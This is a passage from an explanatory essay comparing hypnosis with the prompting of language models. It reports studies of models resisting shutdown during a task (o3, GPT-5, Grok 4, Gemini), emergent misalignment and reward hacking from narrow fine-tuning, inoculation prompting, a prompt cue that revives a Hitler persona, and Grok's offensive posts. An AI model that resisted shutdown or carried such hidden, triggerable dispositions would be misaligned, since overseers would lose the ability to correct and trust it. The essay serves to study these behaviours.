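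One difference is consent. A person normally agrees to hypnosis, knows when it is happening and can decide beforehand to ignore a suggestion. A model can refuse a request in a prompt, but it cannot avoid reading the prompt. Riva and colleagues list informed consent and debriefing as safeguards in hypnosis, and tracking where instructions come from as a safeguard in AI. The AI safeguard protects the model's users and developers, who have not given an attacker permission to instruct the model.

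Reports of experience also differ as evidence. Highly responsive people say that a suggested response feels involuntary, and other evidence sometimes supports them. Lynn and colleagues describe an experiment in which such people followed a suggestion to see colours in a grey pattern. Even without a hypnotic induction, a brain area involved in seeing colour was more active than when they only imagined the colours. A model can write that it felt compelled too, but we should be cautious because Claude Sonnet 5's answers about consciousness changed completely depending on a list of animals. People's reports can also change with the wording of a question, as the arguments over the hidden observer showed, so we need independent evidence in both cases.

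People differ stably in how they respond to hypnotic suggestion, although personality questionnaires hardly predict who will respond to many suggestions. Lynn and colleagues think training can raise responsiveness appreciably. Riva and colleagues see similar differences among models and describe smaller ones as more "suggestible" than large models with extensive safety training. But in the experiments with reversed labels, the larger models were the ones that followed the prompt. A model that resists injected commands may still adopt personas readily, so models may not have a single trait of suggestibility. Developers can also change a model's responses by retraining it, and the change is the same in every copy.

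Finally, a person has a life outside the session. Orne and Evans's subjects reached for the snake partly because they knew what universities and responsible scientists are like, and the experimenters could compare their behaviour under hypnosis with their waking behaviour the next day. A model has no equivalent waking state, because it produces nothing without some text to continue. Researchers can compare its behaviour under different prompts, or with its usual Assistant persona, but that persona is also a response to a prompt. Some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations, but those notes reach the model as part of its next prompt.

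### What survives of the comparison

A weaker form of Riva and colleagues' claim about immediate cues holds. A few words can produce a large response in both people and models, and the response depends on the person or model as well as on the words. This does not require a missing supervisor or imply that the speaker has complete control, and it does not show that the brain and a language model work in similar ways.

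The comparison can also guide experiments. Hypnosis researchers learned to vary what the operator did separately from what the subject expected, and to compare responsive and unresponsive people under the same suggestion. With language models, researchers can similarly change the wording while keeping the weights fixed, then give the same wording to models with different training. The first step is much easier than it is with people, because the model can stay unchanged between prompts. Boix-Adsera and Tessler could put thousands of prompts to the same model, whereas a person given that many suggestions would soon remember earlier ones and begin to guess what the experiment was about.

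## Whose behaviour it is when a model was asked

Changing the prompt's wording and the model's weights separately can show how a response depends on each. But people usually have to judge a model from a few replies that somebody asked for, and they face the same difficulty in judging one another. If a colleague praises her boss at a party, we may conclude that she admires him. If we then learn that he asked her for a speech in his honour, we can infer much less from her praise.

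The psychologist Harold Kelley named this the discounting principle in the early 1970s. Observers give less weight to one possible cause of an action when another plausible cause is present. He called the reverse augmentation. If the colleague praises her boss in front of people who despise him, we become more confident that she means it, because she had a reason to keep quiet.

Kelley thought that people also compare cases. They consider whether others act the same way in that situation, whether this person acts the same way in other situations, and whether she acts the same way each time the original situation recurs. For language models, this means comparing models, comparing prompts and repeating a prompt.

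People often make too little allowance for outside pressure when they infer someone's attitude from their behaviour. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, telling some that the writer had chosen the side and others that an instructor had assigned it. The students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Their average estimates were 59.6 for the favourable essay and 17.4 for the hostile one when they believed the writer had a choice, and 44.1 and 22.9 when they believed the side was assigned.

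The assignment halved the gap between the two estimates, from about 42 points to 21. If the assignment had fully explained the essays, the gap would have disappeared. Psychologists often cite this as an example of reading too much character into behaviour. The students may have had some reason for their estimates, though, since someone who can write a fluent defence of Castro on demand may be a little more likely to sympathise with him.

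Bayesian arithmetic shows why a request should matter so much. Suppose a dishonest programmer hides a security flaw in half of his programs and an honest one does so in 1 per cent. Finding a hidden flaw then multiplies by 50 the odds that the programmer is dishonest. But if a teacher has asked for a flawed program to show a class, perhaps 99 per cent of dishonest programmers and 95 per cent of honest ones will supply one, and the flaw multiplies the odds by only 1.04.

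### A request in the training data

A request can similarly affect what a model learns from an example, as with the models trained on flawed code. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding tasks in which the replies contained security flaws that users hadn't requested and the replies didn't disclose. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or values, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

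They also trained models on two other sets of data, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on computer security. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second set kept the same insecure replies, the request must have changed what the models learned from them.

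In October 2025, two groups published a method based on this effect, and both called it inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested inoculation on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would pick up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. In another test, half the training replies were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When only the Spanish examples carried the instruction,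 it reliably used French.

The researchers then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training examples that cause emergent misalignment. The first contained insecure code, the second contained reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three, while the models kept the narrow habits in the examples. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned writing code but no errors did not have this effect, so the content of the instruction mattered.

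Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used four kinds of flawed training data: programs that cheated on a test, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, mathematics replies that always agreed with the user, and persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit. They trained a small Qwen model entirely on the cheating programs. With two of their four inoculating instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before.

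They also measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training. Instructions that produced more of it generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, so the measure could not help choose among them. Small changes in wording could also have unpredictable effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced later flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

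### Why the request makes a difference

Marks and colleagues explain inoculation with the persona selection model. An assistant that supplies flawed code on request may only be following instructions, so its reply is no longer good evidence of malice. This is Kelley's discounting principle, in which an observer gives less weight to one possible cause of a behaviour when another plausible cause is present, except that here training takes the observer's place.

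Inoculation against Spanish works too, though, and nobody would call speaking Spanish a sign of bad character. Tan and colleagues suggest a more general mechanism. An instruction makes the reply less surprising to the model, so training has less need to change the model's behaviour in all contexts. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures what an instruction contributes by comparing the reply's probability with and without it:

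A = log P(reply | task and instruction) − log P(reply | task alone)

Suppose a model produces flawed code with a probability of 0.1 per cent when given only the task, and 50 per cent when also instructed to include a flaw, and that training aims for 90 per cent. Without the instruction, training must multiply the probability by 900, a change of 6.8 in natural logarithms. With the instruction, the factor is only 1.8, a change of 0.6. The instruction contributes the other 6.2, so training puts much less pressure on the weights to change.

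An instruction's effect can depend on the model's earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob replies in Spanish and one called Alice replies in capitals. In later training, the prompt "You are Bob" limited how much the model learned to reply in Spanish about as well as an instruction that named the language. "You are Alice" was less effective at limiting capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

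Separate support for the persona account comes from GPT-4o's internal activity. One pattern in that activity grew stronger when narrow training made the model misbehave. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the jailbreak prompts that activate this pattern most strongly try to change the Assistant's character. Prompts and training can therefore affect the same part of a model's internal activity.

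In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such patterns in four open models. When they strengthened individual patterns in a well-behaved model, up to 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned. Steering could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

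A pattern found in a model after it becomes misaligned might be only a by-product of the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by finding a set of persona directions before any such training. When the researchers removed these directions during training, the misalignment did not return, even in a second pass through the data.

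Other researchers explain emergent misalignment differently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to the erosion of earlier safety training. On this account, narrow training would uncover old behaviour instead of selecting a villainous character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model loses some of its ability to keep different characters apart. As a test, it proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires as various characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, a general loss of that ability could not be the whole explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) doubts that the persona findings generalise, because they depend heavily on particular training datasets.

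The erosion theory does not easily explain inoculation. If insecure replies simply wore away safety training, they should do so whether or not anyone had requested them. A defender could answer that a requested reply changes the weights less, as in the calculation above, and so causes less erosion. Inoculation therefore shows that a request limits what a model learns from training, but not that what it learns concerns a character.

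### What the request leaves behind

A model trained on requests to write flawed code for a teacher may become more dangerous, though a person who once did the same probably would not. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code written for educational purposes and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they put each question inside a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message, so the message alone did not cause the increase. GPT-4o, given the same insecure training, reached only 0.3 per cent.

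Inoculation could even make the unwanted behaviour stronger under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions answered with facts from Hitler's life. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a later question used that format and asked for the model's name, versions trained without an added instruction answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. Most versions trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so 1 per cent of the time or less. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the name in a substantial share of replies.

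The last result shows that an instruction's meaning can be a poor predictor of its effect. Training had turned the prompt's wording into a cue, although anyone reading it would expect the model to avoid such characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt tends to bring back an inoculated behaviour when it puts the model into an internal state like the one it was in during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence comes from Qwen models and two behaviours, and it does not establish that the internal state causes the behaviour.

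Jones and Harris's students inferred too much from essays written on request. Someone who tested an inoculated model only with standard questions would infer too little, because the model has a real disposition that appears in a narrow set of circumstances. Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on its own replies, instead of another model's, weakened the disposition but did not always remove it. In one experiment, after GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, the original instruction still made 11.6 per cent of its answers to other questions misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's replies.

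### Models that would not shut down

Tests of dangerous behaviour raise the same problem, because researchers have to write a prompt that describes the situation. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises the fuller study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted it as resistance if a model still managed to answer later problems.

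OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. We should discount this result heavily by Kelley's principle, because the user had asked for answers and nobody had told the models to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they said that this instruction took priority over all others.

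Grok 4's behaviour under the milder instructions is better evidence about the model, because it persisted despite a request to stop. Comparing models also helps, since the same instruction nearly eliminated resistance in o3 and GPT-5.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered another explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied the user's first message, and ran each version 1,000 times. The table gives the share of runs in which Gemini accepted the shutdown.

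| User's first message | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| A warning that a shutdown may come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| A statement that shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes Gemini look more resistant than Palisade's measure would have. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than immediately running the next command as a failure, even an attempt to submit the finished answers early. In a further test, the order to shut down came after Gemini had completed its task, and Gemini always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in that test and when given the clearest messages.

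Gemini's written reasoning was consistent with this. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning contained statements that it had to finish its main task or save its work. In 89 per cent of these failures, the reasoning also mentioned the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. The two researchers concluded that unclear instructions, rather than a drive to survive, explained the resistance. They did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to detect one.

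One critic of the post argued that the behaviour was not harmless just because a clear instruction stopped it. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, so a capable model may decide to do it wherever nobody has thought to forbid it. A defender replied that the goal had come from the prompt, and that developers are much safer if they can set a model's goals and priorities in plain language than if the model carries its own goal from one conversation to the next. The critic answered that the danger would be similar if a model worked out the value of avoiding shutdown afresh in each conversation.

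Another reader thought the original instructions were already clear, since a student who has been told to let someone take his pen during a quiz would not normally hide it. The researchers instead compared Gemini's situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player wonders whether the announcement is part of the puzzle.

Palisade and its critics disagreed less than the debate suggested. Palisade's researchers also attributed much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, and said they had never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive. But they disputed how completely clear instructions solved the problem. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own test and confirmed that these worked less well than DeepMind's prompts.

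Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise this kind of research more broadly. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unknowingly cued the signs they hoped to see. They suggest repeating tests of AI "scheming" with a harmless story. If a user tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better, the model may waver between them. The instructions would conflict in the same way as in many scheming tests, but nobody would take the wavering as evidence of a threat.

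Like the experiments with people who pretended to be hypnotised, the dessert test would check whether a simpler explanation is enough. Even if it is, there remains the practical problem that an agent can do more damage by wavering over a shutdown command than over a dessert.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance does not reveal his own desires or predict what he will do outside the fiction. But a model is always playing some role, and in ordinary use it sometimes has access to real files and accounts. Its behaviour in a staged scene could therefore matter a great deal if users' prompts sometimes create similar scenes. Researchers would need to know how similar the scenes must be for the behaviour to recur. Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, in which resisting shutdown caused no significant harm.

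### Grok's offensive posts

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. A few days later xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the chatbot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. The change had added old instructions to the prompt for about sixteen hours. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

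This explanation attributes the behaviour to outside instructions, and the timing supports it. But none of the lines xAI quoted told Grok to praise Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues later used almost the same two lines as system text for GPT-4.1. The lines did not make the ordinary model misaligned, or a version trained on secure code. But a version trained on insecure code with an inoculating instruction gave misaligned answers especially often. The effect of the lines therefore depended heavily on the model's weights.

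The experiment did not reproduce what happened on X, because its questions did not come from a thread of extremist posts. GPT-4.1 might have done worse in such a thread. To find out how much Grok's own training contributed, someone would have to give the same instructions and threads to Grok and to other models.

### Dividing the credit

Even if researchers ran that comparison, there may be no single answer to what share of the behaviour came from the prompt. In an invented example, two models receive a request that adds 6 to the log-odds of a certain response. One model starts at −8 and the other at −4.

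| Model | Neutral prompt | With the request | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at −8 | 0.03% | 12% | 12 points |
| Starts at −4 | 2% | 88% | 86 points |

The effects add in log-odds. Going from the reluctant model with a neutral prompt to the willing model with the request adds 6 for the request and 4 for the difference between the models. The order in which we make the two changes doesn't matter, so we could credit the request with 60 per cent of the total change.

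If we measure the change in probabilities, the request's share of it depends on whether we add the request or change the model first. The whole change is about 88 percentage points. If we add the request first, it contributes 12 points (14 per cent of the total) and the change of model contributes 76. If we change the model first, that contributes only 2 points and the request contributes 86 (98 per cent).

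Log-odds have the advantage that the shares add up, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the probability that it will produce a harmful response. The shares also add up only approximately in real models, as the experiments with lists of animals showed.

The example also helps us interpret the GPT-4.1 results. A prompt that seems harmless in an ordinary model may have made a bad response much more likely, but still too rare for a test to detect.

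The biologist Richard Lewontin made a more general argument in 1974, in a debate over how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. If two people build a wall by each laying bricks, we can find each person's share by counting the bricks they laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't find their shares by measuring the mortar and the bricks, because each person's work depends on the other's. A prompt and a set of weights are more like the second pair.

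Lewontin also examined the usual statistical method, which divides the variation in a trait among its causes. The result holds only for the range of genes and environments in the study. Similarly, if one model receives a thousand different prompts, any systematic differences between its replies come from the prompts, and if thirteen models receive the same prompt, any such differences come from the models. Schlatter and colleagues' comparison between models and Google DeepMind's comparison between prompts could each identify a real cause of resistance, but neither could show how much of the resistance in a single run was due to that cause.

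We can still answer narrower questions, such as whether a particular response would have occurred with another prompt or another model, and how often. These answers are enough to choose a fix. A developer could rewrite an instruction that causes trouble in every model, but would do better to retrain a model that misbehaves under instructions other models handle safely.

### Credit and blame

Even a complete account of the causes would not settle who is to blame. Suppose a pharmacist fills a forged prescription, so that she and the forger both help cause the result. She may be blameless if the forgery was excellent, but she was careless if it was obvious. Her causal contribution is the same in both cases, but she could reasonably have noticed only the obvious forgery.

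Blame for a model's behaviour depends on what people knew, could foresee and had a duty to prevent. A user who works hard to get instructions for a poison is to blame for trying, even if the model was easily persuaded. The developer may also be at fault for releasing a model so easy to persuade. A user who unknowingly includes a trigger phrase in an innocent question is not to blame, even if the model would have behaved differently without it. Courts have long separated influence from guilt, as in the trial of Gabrielle Bompard.

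Whether a model itself could deserve blame depends on whether it can understand reasons and act on them in the way that blame requires. Showing that a response came mainly from the weights would not establish that it can, just as a car's brakes can cause a crash without the car being to blame.

The law can often assign liability without tracing a reply to its source. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger told a British Columbia tribunal that the airline's chatbot had wrongly said he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website.

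In many legal systems, when two people together cause a loss, the victim can recover the whole amount from either, so shares of legal responsibility also don't have to add up to one. In the Grok case, xAI both trained the model and ran the software that added the instructions. Finding out whether the model or the software contributed more would affect what xAI had to repair, but xAI would be responsible for both.
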